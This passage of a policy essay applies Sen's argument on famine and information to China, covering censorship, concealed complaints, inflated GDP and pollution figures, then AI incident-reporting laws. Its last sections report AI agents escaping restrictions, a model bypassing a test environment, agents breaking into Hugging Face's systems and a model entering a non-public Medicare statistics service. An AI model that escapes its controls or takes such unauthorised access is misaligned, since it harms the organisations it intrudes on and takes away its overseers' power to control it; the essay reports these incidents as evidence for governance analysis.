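| Share of people undernourished, 2022–24 (UN Food and Agriculture Organization) | below 2.5 per cent | 12 per cent |

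India has closed much of the gap with China in survival. The difference in life expectancy has fallen from 13 years in 1980 to 6. If India had China's present child death rate, about half a million fewer Indian children would die each year, compared with an equivalent figure of 2.7 million in 1986. The gap in nutrition is still very large. Sen observes in *Why India Trails China* that Indians buy more newspapers every day than people in any other country, but that India is far behind China in essential public services.

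India's main response to endemic hunger is the National Food Security Act of 2013. It entitles up to 75 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban population to subsidised grain, usually 5 kilos per person a month, which the government has supplied free since 2023. Pregnant women and young children are entitled to meals, and a state that fails to supply the food must pay an allowance instead. This is an entitlement in Sen's sense because an individual can claim it, whereas China's law gives officials duties toward their superiors. But the Indian government still bases the number of recipients on the 2011 census, and in 2020 Drèze and the economist Reetika Khera estimated that more than 100 million people were missing out as a result.

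Cheap grain may also be the wrong remedy for badly nourished children, who need a varied diet, clean water and protection from repeated infections. Before the act, Gaiha, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009), in *On Hunger and Child Mortality in India*, found no significant link between the amount of subsidised grain a state distributed and child undernutrition or mortality. They did find less undernutrition where people had more exposure to the media, which would suggest that news can help with chronic hunger too. Neither result is strong, because the study compared only 17 states. In its analysis of calorie shortages, none of the six explanatory variables was significant until the researchers switched to a method that left out two states.

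Every year India's government disputes the Global Hunger Index, a ranking published by European charities that placed India 107th of 121 countries in 2022. The Ministry of Women and Child Development dismissed that year's edition as misinformation. It complained that the undernourishment figure rested on an opinion poll of 3,000 people, though the publishers say it comes mainly from national food supply data. Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Global Hunger Index*, agree with some of the government's criticism. Three of the index's four components measure stunting, wasting (being too thin for one's height) and child mortality, all of which have causes besides hunger. The weights are also arbitrary. A fall of one percentage point in child deaths counts the same as a fall of one point in the share of people short of calories.

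Their larger complaint is that the quarrel over a foreign index distracts people from the government's own figures. The National Family Health Survey found wasting in 19.8 per cent of young children in 2005–06 and 19.3 per cent in 2019–21, and severe wasting increased. Stunting fell from 48 to 35.5 per cent over the same period, mostly before 2016. Even in the richest two-fifths of households, about a quarter of children were stunted, which points to disease and diet as well as poverty. The international growth standard is based partly on healthy Indian children, which counts against some commentators' argument that Indian children are naturally shorter.

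In the latest of these surveys, stunting had risen in several better-off states, including Gujarat, Maharashtra and even Kerala. Tamil Nadu, which has a reputation for well-run village centres for mothers and young children, continued to make progress.

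## Tests of whether Chinese officials pass on bad news

A village with spare grain can survive false reports from its officials, but most dangers other than famine leave less room for error. Leaders in Beijing need local information to deal with poisoned rivers, failing banks, and outbreaks like SARS and COVID-19, which local officials at first concealed. Much of this information still reaches them through officials whose careers it may damage. Since Mao's death, leaders have looked for ways to get it without allowing an opposition or a fully free press. Researchers have used leaked emails, electricity figures, satellite images and air monitors to test how well these efforts have worked.

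### Why a ruler might allow some journalism

*Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’* (Marquis, 2023) describes the "dictator's dilemma". A ruler who cannot or will not find out how discontented people are does not know how much to repress or concede. A free press would help him by exposing officials who steal or neglect their work. But it would also show angry citizens how many others are angry, which makes it easier for them to organise.

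The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). Their dictator wants officials to work hard but cannot see whether they do. He could send inspectors, but inspectors and officials can agree to hide failures and share the gains. Newspapers are harder to bribe, so he can use their reports to reward good officials and dismiss bad ones. But his subjects read them too, and may revolt if they learn how badly he governs. Oil brings in money even when officials do their jobs badly, and it makes power more worth keeping. The model therefore predicts less press freedom in dictatorships with more oil, and the economists found this pattern when they compared countries over time.

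China has little oil for its size, so it should have a relatively free press under the model. Yet Reporters Without Borders ranked it 178th of 180 countries in 2025. That single ranking doesn't show that Chinese censors protect some people much more than others.

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) models a government that lets reporters investigate lower officials but controls how many of their stories appear. In a simplified example, suppose a county official can make 100,000 yuan by selling flood relief, but would lose a career worth 400,000 yuan if a newspaper exposed him. He will be deterred if the chance of exposure is more than one in four. Suppose also that people begin to organise after reading about more than ten such scandals in a year. In a calm year with 20 scandals, censors can let newspapers print half of them, which is enough to deter officials. In a bad year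 with 60, they can allow only a sixth, which is too few.

If five of the scandals spread online whatever the censors do, newspapers can print only five more. Similarly, in Lorentzen's model, the government may give the press less freedom when there is information it can't control, such as news on the internet.

Journalism on these terms would be a poor safeguard against a famine like China's. In 1959 officials were failing in many provinces at once, which is when such a government would allow the least reporting. The model also covers only reporting on lower officials, but the Great Leap Forward was Mao's own policy.

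### What censors allow

Evidence from social media fits the idea that censors mainly fear organisation. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 services before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Censors often left up even harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

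The limits look narrower in *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018), a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They tended to tolerate criticism of public services and to block challenges to the party's right to lead. They were far more likely to censor an item that contained both. The sample is small, and people may not do at work what they say in a survey. But the result matters for reporting on famine, because a report that villagers are hungry criticises a service, while one that blames their hunger on the party's main policy also challenges the party's right to lead.

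Local officials also control the newspapers that might expose them. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that in covering the national anti-corruption campaign, local papers reported less on scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in them. The gap was larger when the official was well connected and smaller at papers that relied on advertising, which had a commercial reason to print what readers wanted.

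Commercial papers, which multiplied in the 1990s, partly avoided local control by investigating other provinces. Provincial leaders complained, and the party restricted the practice in the mid-2000s. Some watchdog reporting survives. Lingua Sinica describes an investigation by *Southern Weekly*, a Guangdong paper, into township leaders who gambled inside the local police station and pressed a man named Wang to file false expense claims. The leaders' bills at four restaurants rose from 70,000 yuan in 2022 to nearly 200,000 in 2023. Townships are the lowest level of Chinese government, so this is the kind of target one would expect from Lorentzen's model.

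Reporters in China once had more freedom to write about the economy than about politics. According to *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020), the party has since restricted economic journalism, and the authorities have arrested people for reporting bad economic news. State firms and large private companies also press the government to censor stories that would hurt them, according to the article.

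### The channels rebuilt after 1978

Chinese leaders have never relied on published news alone. Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write internal reports on strikes, disasters and official abuses that the public does not see. A leader who reads one may write an instruction in the margin, which obliges someone to act. These reports existed under Mao, but the purge after the Lushan meeting made it dangerous to write them honestly. After 1978 the party revived them and added other channels, including opinion surveys, telephone hotlines and, later, government websites for complaints. Offices for "letters and visits" receive petitions in writing or in person. Central inspection teams, which Xi Jinping has used heavily since 2013, spend weeks in a province interviewing officials and collecting tips.

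The political scientist Martin Dimitrov spent fifteen years studying such systems, mainly in China and Bulgaria. His book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) distinguishes information that a state extracts, for instance through surveillance, from information that citizens volunteer. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in a 2023 interview that he considers complaints especially reliable, because people who know the police are watching may pretend to support the government, while someone who wants an unpaid pension has no reason to pretend that it arrived.

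Communist officials came to regard complaints as a sign of trust. A Bulgarian administrator who received very few said that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it, according to CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023). Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun, also said that more complaints meant more trust. China does poorly by this measure, with the lowest complaint rate of the communist countries Dimitrov compared. He thinks people protest in the streets when they stop complaining to officials. In March 2023 the government placed the national petitions office directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, which Dimitrov interprets as an attempt to get people to complain to officials again.

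For years the central government ranked localities by how many of their residents came to Beijing to petition. Local officials responded by catching some petitioners on the way and holding them in unofficial "black jails", much as their predecessors had held back letters from Xinyang. The government dropped the ranking in 2013.

Dimitrov's argument is also about discontent rather than harm. These channels exist to keep the party in power, so they work best for people whose anger might threaten it. By his account, they work worst among ethnic and religious minorities concentrated in their own regions, where the state recruits few informants, receives few complaints and has tended to rely on repression instead.

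Good information does not always lead to action, either. Bulgaria's leaders knew in detail during the 1980s how unpopular they were becoming, but the economy was too weak to pay for concessions, and people were no longer afraid enough for selective repression to work. Dimitrov attributes the collapse of 1989 to a failure to act on known facts. His case is a government unable to save itself rather than one unwilling to save villagers, but both fail at the last of the four steps.

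### Collective leadership and its decline

The leaders who took over after Mao's death in 1976 had seen what happened when nobody could contradict him. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms. By 2002 the party had an informal rule that members of its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, would not begin a new term at 68 or older. Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao that year, and Hu handed it to Xi Jinping in 2012. Between the two handovers, the Standing Committee made major decisions more or less collectively.

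These arrangements gave people a better chance of correcting a mistake. An official could take bad news to a second leader if the first did not want it, and a new leader could abandon a policy without admitting to having been wrong. The new coalition in Bihar had this second advantage in 1967, and China gave up collective farming only after Mao died. But the norms were weak. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping and other elders, several of them officially retired, removed the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed using force against the protesters in Beijing.

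Xi has reversed much of this. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The vote mattered partly as a signal, because the presidency is less powerful than the post of general secretary, which had never had a formal term limit. In October 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary at 69 and filled the Standing Committee with allies.

Xi has also strengthened inspections and punished far more officials for corruption than previous leaders did. So officials have more reason to fear that Beijing will discover their misconduct, and probably more reason not to tell Xi that one of his policies is failing. No study has cleanly measured this effect on what officials tell Xi, because researchers cannot see what they withhold.

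### What one prefecture left out

*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) examines both what officials reported to their superiors and what they held back, whereas most studies can examine only the information that reached a particular office. It uses emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China, a level of government between the county and the province. The department's staff monitored online complaints and wrote regular summaries. They sent some to the provincial government and kept others inside the prefecture.

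Between January and November 2014 the staff recorded 1,412 distinct complaints in these summaries. Pan and Chen read and classified each one, and compared those that went up to the province with those that did not.

| Subject of the complaint | Number | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 (22 per cent) |
| Wrongdoing in counties where prefecture leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 (38 per cent) |
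| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 (50 per cent) |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 (42 per cent) |

The article gives the first figure as 31 per cent, but 17 out of 78 is 22 per cent. After allowing for other features of the complaints, Pan and Chen estimate that accusations against the prefecture were 21 percentage points less likely to be passed upward than other complaints.

The staff also seem to have protected their leaders' friends. They told the province about a police chief in one county whose men had allegedly tortured suspects and denied them water for about 30 hours, but they did not pass on a complaint that officers in another county had beaten people for amusement outside a conference on maintaining social stability. The statistical evidence for this favouritism is weaker, because with all the controls included, a gap this large between counties with ties to the leaders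 and those without could arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

Another result, more directly relevant to famine, is that complaints affecting several households were 46 percentage points less likely to reach the province than those affecting one. Only about 70 of the complaints concerned a single household, so the estimate is rough. The most favourably worded complaints were also 51 percentage points more likely to reach the province than the most negative. Of the 643 summaries in the whole archive, only 20 described the public mood as negative, and always with some qualification.

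Staff in a prefecture's propaganda department can withhold bad news without lying. The prefecture's Party leaders control their promotions, and the rules call for regular reports on public opinion but do not require the department to report everything. Leaving out the worst complaint of the week is much harder to detect than inventing a harvest, as officials did in 1959, because an inspector could in principle disprove the harvest.

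Provincial officials could have found most of the complaints themselves, because 84 per cent were on websites that the prefecture could not censor. Pan and Chen infer that provincial officials were not looking, since concealment would otherwise have been too risky. The provincial officials may instead have known and not minded. The emails also do not record what people said on the telephone.

It is harder to judge how typical the prefecture was. Pan and Chen sampled 54 others and found similar career incentives among the leaders of 45. But they measured ambition by party rank, following the article by Kung and Chen that is now in doubt. The counts of complaints do not depend on that measure.

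The central government has more staff and computers than a province, and can search for bad news itself. The economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Millions of the posts were about protests and strikes, and these were often detailed enough to predict particular events. Pan and Chen report that posts linking a named official to corruption also predicted which officials the central authorities would later charge.

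The posts may have prompted some of the charges, or investigators and the public may have heard the same rumours. Either way, leaders could read the information, though Qin and colleagues estimated that someone would need 2,080 hours to pick out three years of strikes from the relevant posts. Their data end in 2013. That year the authorities began a campaign against popular Weibo commentators and made it a crime to post a false rumour that 500 people shared, so an official looking for complaints today would probably find fewer.

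### Growth figures

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later prime minister, told American diplomats that China's GDP figures were "man-made", according to their report, which later leaked. He tracked Liaoning's economy using electricity use, rail freight and bank loans, and treated the other figures as "for reference only".

*Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) bases a test on Li's remark. GDP figures can decide an official's career, whereas few people pay attention to electricity figures. If officials inflate GDP to win promotion, reported GDP growth should exceed growth in electricity use by more in years when a province changes its party secretary or governor. In 30 provinces between 2000 and 2009, the difference was about one percentage point higher in those years. In quarterly data, it was higher by 1 to 1.5 points, or slightly more. The difference also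 fell sharply in the year after a change, perhaps because new leaders wanted a low starting point.

Leaders might instead produce a real boom before they leave their posts, by spending on things that use little electricity. Wallace allowed for growth in services and construction, the most likely forms of such spending, and the result hardly changed. Provinces' results also tend to match their plans suspiciously well. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters* describes a study in which almost every provincial leader beat the official growth target, many only narrowly.

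Li plainly did not believe the figures, and other leaders probably didn't either. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) finds that Chinese leaders use informal channels in place of formal economic reporting. This helps only leaders who have informal contacts, and those contacts have their own interests, which may affect what they report.

The National Bureau of Statistics also corrects for exaggeration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Forensic Examination of China’s National Accounts* that it has to because local governments pay for its local offices and decide who gets promoted there, although the offices formally belong to the bureau. From the mid-2000s the provinces' figures added up to about 5 per cent more than the bureau's own total for the country. Almost all of the discrepancy was in industrial output and investment,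 where superiors rewarded local leaders for their figures. The consumption figures, which mattered less for officials' careers, agreed closely.

Chen and colleagues checked the bureau's corrections against value-added tax receipts, which are hard to exaggerate because the government has to actually receive the money. The corrections were about right until 2007–08. Local exaggeration then increased, but the corrections did not keep up. By their estimate, growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. If the figure for 2010 was right, the economy in 2016 was about a tenth smaller than reported. A second method, using night lights, electricity, freight and trade, also suggests that the corrections were too small.

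In 2017, by contrast, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights to argue that China's growth may have been higher than the official figures, so the size of the national error is unsettled. The evidence that provinces exaggerated is much stronger. Liaoning admitted in January 2017 that its local governments had faked fiscal data for several years, and Inner Mongolia admitted a year later that about 40 per cent of its reported industrial output for 2016 did not exist. Since 2019 the national bureau has calculated provincial GDP itself.

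Why the corrections fell behind is also unclear. The bureau may have lacked the data to fully correct local officials' figures, or national leaders may have preferred the higher figures, since the national government, too, had promised fast growth. Better information from the provinces would solve only the first problem.

### Growth figures across political systems

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, looks at whether autocracies in general overstate their growth. Richer places give off more light at night, and satellites record it without asking anyone's permission. The method can be written as

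ln(GDP) = a + (b + cA) × ln(light),

where A is higher in more autocratic countries. If b is 0.3, a 10 per cent increase in light goes with about 3 per cent more GDP in a democracy, for which A is zero. If c is positive, the same increase in light goes with a larger rise in reported GDP in an autocracy. Martinez finds that c is positive, and calculates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. This means that a true rate of 2 per cent becomes 2.7, not 37.

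An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), tests whether growth produces less light in autocracies because their economies are different. It finds that industrial structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices do not explain the gap. The gap is also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more to gain by exaggerating. Differences in how economies use light would not easily explain this timing. *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, by Magee and Doces, also uses night lights and finds that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The two estimates agree for a country whose true growth is between about 1.4 and 4.3 per cent.

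The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, attributes the difference to the checks and balances in democracies. This supports part of Sen's argument, because all governments would like to exaggerate growth, but some have critics who can expose them. However, the 35 per cent is an average for many countries, not an estimate for China, and it does not show whether the rulers believe the figures.

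### Recent rules and vanishing data

In September 2024 China's legislature revised the Statistics Law to increase the penalties for falsifying data and to write the party's leadership of statistical work into the law. The changes give Beijing more power over counties that report nonexistent factories, but they don't authorize anyone to contradict Beijing.

National authorities have meanwhile published less. In August 2023 the statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached 21.3 per cent. When it resumed in January 2024, it excluded students from the measure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that hundreds of other data series had disappeared, including some on land sales and foreign investment. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the economy grew by 2.4 to 2.8 per cent in 2024, about half the official figure of 5 per cent.

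Gao Shanwen, an economist at a state-owned brokerage, told an audience in Washington in December 2024 that growth in recent years might have averaged about 2 per cent. According to the *Journal*, Xi was angry, and the authorities barred Gao from speaking in public. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that spread "negative emotions", including excessive pessimism about the economy.

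Leaders may still see the unpublished figures. But outside economists can no longer check them, and someone inside the bureau who finds a mistake is less likely to hear that others have found it too.

### Air pollution before and after automatic monitors

The clearest evidence of concealment comes from pollution readings, because the central government changed who collected them. Before 2013 cities mostly reported their own air quality, and officials earned credit for "blue sky days", when pollution stayed below a set limit. Cities reported an unusually large number of days just below that limit. Wallace compares the official readings with those the American embassy in Beijing published from its own monitor. On one day in October 2011 the embassy's reading was above the top of the scale, while the city described the air as "slightly polluted". Part of the difference arose because the two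 measured particles of different sizes and the city had moved its monitors towards the suburbs.

The government then built a national network of about 1,500 stations that send their readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and just after each switch to automatic reporting. Actual pollution should have been much the same on both sides of the date, so a sudden jump in the reported figures suggests that the earlier ones were false. In 654 such comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher.

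Differences between the old and new equipment could account for some of the jump. But the working-paper version of *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* found more under-reporting in cities that were poorer and had dirtier air, and officials in the dirtier cities had more to hide. After the changeover, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that they would have been more careful earlier if the old figures had been accurate.

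Officials can also distort readings from automatic monitors. In 2016 officials in Xi'an put cotton gauze over the air intakes of monitoring stations to lower the readings, and courts later convicted several of them. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a study of pollution control in China, describes a subtler method. According to a discussant's summary from May 2026, local authorities formed new ties with the monitors through procurement after a reform, and under-reporting followed. Someone has to install and maintain the machines, and whoever chooses that contractor has some influence over the readings.

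### Which steps have improved

The state can now notice harm much more easily when an instrument can measure it. Satellites can estimate a county's harvest well enough to expose an exaggeration like the fourfold one in Shandong in 1958. But no instrument detects torture in a police station or an illegal land seizure, so the state still depends on people willing to complain about such abuses.

Beijing receives bad news more reliably when the information skips the levels of government in between, as it does when it comstraight from an automatic monitor or a tax office. When it still passes through each level, the leaked emails suggest that officials can remove whatever embarrasses them. Reporting has therefore improved greatly for air pollution and probably considerably for industrial output, but it is doubtful that it has improved much for abuses by local governments. It has improved least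 for people in minority regions, who have the least reason to trust the channels open to them.

China's leaders no longer take impressive figures at face value, but suspicion can also mislead them. The 2000 census implied a fertility rate of about 1.2 children per woman. Family-planning officials thought parents were hiding births, as many had done, and kept using a figure of about 1.8. From 2004 a group of demographers petitioned the leadership to relax the birth limits. The 2010 census again gave about 1.2, and the government kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015. Mao's officials had made a similar mistake when they assumed that hungry peasants were hiding grain.

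The one-child policy also shows that collective leadership did not guarantee quick correction of mistakes. Three general secretaries in a row kept the policy, even though demographers could criticise it fairly openly. Air pollution was dealt with much faster. Fine-particle pollution fell by about 40 per cent between 2013 and 2021, after the government closed or cleaned up factories and restricted coal. Smog troubled the capital and the urban middle class, and leaders breathed it themselves. They could also blame it on factories and local officials without giving up a policy that defined their rule. None of this applied to villagers' lack of health insurance, which the government took a quarter of a century to address.

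Sensors work best for checking whether subordinates are obeying a leader's orders, but they are much less useful when the orders are wrong, because the leader also decides what the sensors measure. Xi had closely identified himself with China's campaign to stop every outbreak of COVID-19, which produced exceptionally detailed data on infections. In 2022 people in many cities took a test every two or three days. No comparable system counted patients who died because a hospital would not admit them without a recent test, or workers who ran out of money during a lockdown. People described such cases online, but censors deleted many of the posts.

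The government dropped most of its Covid controls on 7 December 2022, less than two weeks after protests in several cities. The virus was by then spreading too fast to contain, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed. But the leaders had known for months that the lockdowns were costly and that the new variant was harder to stop, and they had repeatedly told officials to persevere. In the famine, satellite estimates of the harvest could have ended the belief in 100 million tonnes of grain that did not exist, which alone might have saved millions of people. But the estimates would not have stopped Mao from punishing Peng Dehuai.

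## Laws, disclosures and incidents as evidence on AI warnings

Sen's argument is about food, so applying it to artificial intelligence is an inference. But a warning about AI depends on the same four steps. Someone has to notice that a system is dangerous, and people who can restrain its developer have to hear the warning, believe it, and act in time. The most important danger here is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it.

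### Loss of control in Chinese official documents

China's government named this danger early. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024 by a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, lists the risk that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It comes last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The technical measures for these risks are to check training data and outputs for bias, and to give AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors emergency controls. Neither measure would help anyone notice if a model in a laboratory began to behave this way.

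A second version followed in September 2025. It adds that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it begins to seek power (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Its remedies include "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and human control at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

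Neither version is binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into enforceable standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first framework, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. But labelling has little to do with loss of control, and Sheehan and Singer find that China's binding AI rules have mainly dealt with political content. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

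In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes an official passage that contains the same phrase and calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This matters because officials in China's system try to tell leaders what they want to hear. An official who raises loss of control today is repeating Xi's own concern, whereas one who reported a poor harvest in 1959 was contradicting Mao. But Xi's government is also promoting AI throughout the economy under a plan called AI Plus. An official should be fairly safe reporting that one company's model is dangerous, but much less safe reporting that the plan is moving too fast.

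In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The reported duties cover how a company handles its own failures, and none requires it to tell anyone else about them.

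China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has proposed a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also said AI was developing faster than the law. But most of the dangers he described come from enemies, such as foreign spies, hackers and people who use AI to spread political rumours. A platform designed around these threats would probably detect an attack from abroad sooner than a mistake by a Chinese laboratory.

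In July 2026, an industry ministry institute began building a safety benchmark that may have a similar gap. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not a separate dimension, though tests for it might come under value alignment.

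### China's incident-reporting rules

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, require companies to report within hours. According to China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident to the responsible agency and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the internet regulator, which then has one hour to inform the national office. A company's report could therefore reach Beijing within five hours. By comparison, a frank report on Xinyang reached Mao in 1960, about six months after deaths there had peaked.

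The rules also give managers reasons to be honest. If a late or false report causes significant harm, the people responsible face heavier penalties, while a company that took precautions and reported properly may get a lighter penalty or none. Individuals can call a hotline, so a worried engineer can report a problem without going through their employer. But the rules do not protect that engineer from dismissal, and they do not provide for reports to be published.

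China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules cover model misbehaviour only when it does damage. An incident must harm networks, information systems or data and have an adverse effect on the country, society and the economy. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) lists the thresholds, which include a leak of more than a million people's personal information or direct losses of more than five million yuan. The rules would cover an agent that shut down a city's water supply, but not a model that deceived its testers or left a test environment without damaging anything. Yet if hackers put banned content on the home page of a government website for more than half an hour, the operator has to report it.

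The reporting duty also covers only incidents that damage China's public interest, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. So a Chinese company whose agent broke into a foreign firm's computers might not have to tell anyone.

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. When an unfamiliar pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases from the system. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that the central health authorities first learned of the outbreak from internal documents leaked online. A reporting deadline begins only once somebody decides that an event qualifies. That decision is easiest to postpone when the danger is of a kind no official has seen before,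 as many of the first serious AI failures are likely to be.

### What Chinese companies publish

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published results specific to 31 of the models. Only nine of these, about 1 per cent of all releases, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

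The count probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. It gives a minor variant the same weight as a company's most powerful model, and it includes many older models that could do little harm. It also covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show how they compare with American ones.

The companies may have tested more models privately, and the government may have seen some of the results. Since 2023 providers of many public chatbots have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The national standard for such services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, considers it unclear whether the state can enforce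 the stricter parts when companies are competing so fiercely.

Test results that only regulators see are like the internal reports that Xinhua journalists write for China's leaders. The results can inform the government, but the public can't tell whether a company tested for the right dangers or whether officials ignored a bad result.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly avoid this problem. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Foreign testers can discover such behaviour without Chinese officials' cooperation, much as a satellite can measure a harvest. This check would disappear if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their best models. In one of ChinaTalk's three scenarios for a very powerful Chinese model, only laboratories and ministries have access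 to it and everyone else hears rumours.

### Reporting laws in democracies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

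Unlike the Chinese rules, the Californian law covers some behaviour that has not yet caused damage. A company must report a model that deceives the company to evade its controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and counts loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market, although AI agents can escape at that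 stage too.

New York passed a law similar to California's in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. India has no equivalent law. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and propose a national database of AI incidents. So India, whose newspapers and elections inspired Sen's argument, puts the least legal pressure on AI companies to report.

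| | Deadline for reporting | Misbehaviour that injures nobody | Employees who give a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 to 4 hours | Covered if it damages networks, systems or data seriously enough | Hotline, but no protection in the rules |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Some deception of the developer | Protected if they tell certain superiors, the attorney general or federal authorities |
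| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | General employment law |
| European Union | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Protected when reporting breaches of the law, and in some cases when going to the press |
| India | None specific to AI | Voluntary reporting proposed | No protection specific to AI |

These deadlines affect only reporting, one of the four steps. Suppose a laboratory takes 30 days to recognise a dangerous behaviour and 15 to report it, and the government then takes 60 days to accept the finding and 90 to act. Cutting the reporting time from 15 days to five hours would shorten the 195-day process by less than 8 per cent.

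The democratic laws also do little to inform voters. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year. Its official channel, too, resembles an internal report, so the public depends mostly on what companies, victims and employees choose to reveal.

California's new protection for employees covers only those who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it does not extend to talking to a newspaper. European law protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI work in the United States. Contracts can also stop employees from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after the news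 site Vox revealed it, a small example of a free press removing a barrier to criticism.

### Escaped agents and public resignations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because it found the more restricted American models less useful. OpenAI has also disclosed that during an internal exercise in June, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian service that provides Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had made similar disclosures.

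These disclosures show that companies in a democracy sometimes publish embarrassing news, but not how much goes unpublished. Hugging Face had evidence on its own servers and could have disclosed the incident whatever OpenAI did. But when an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

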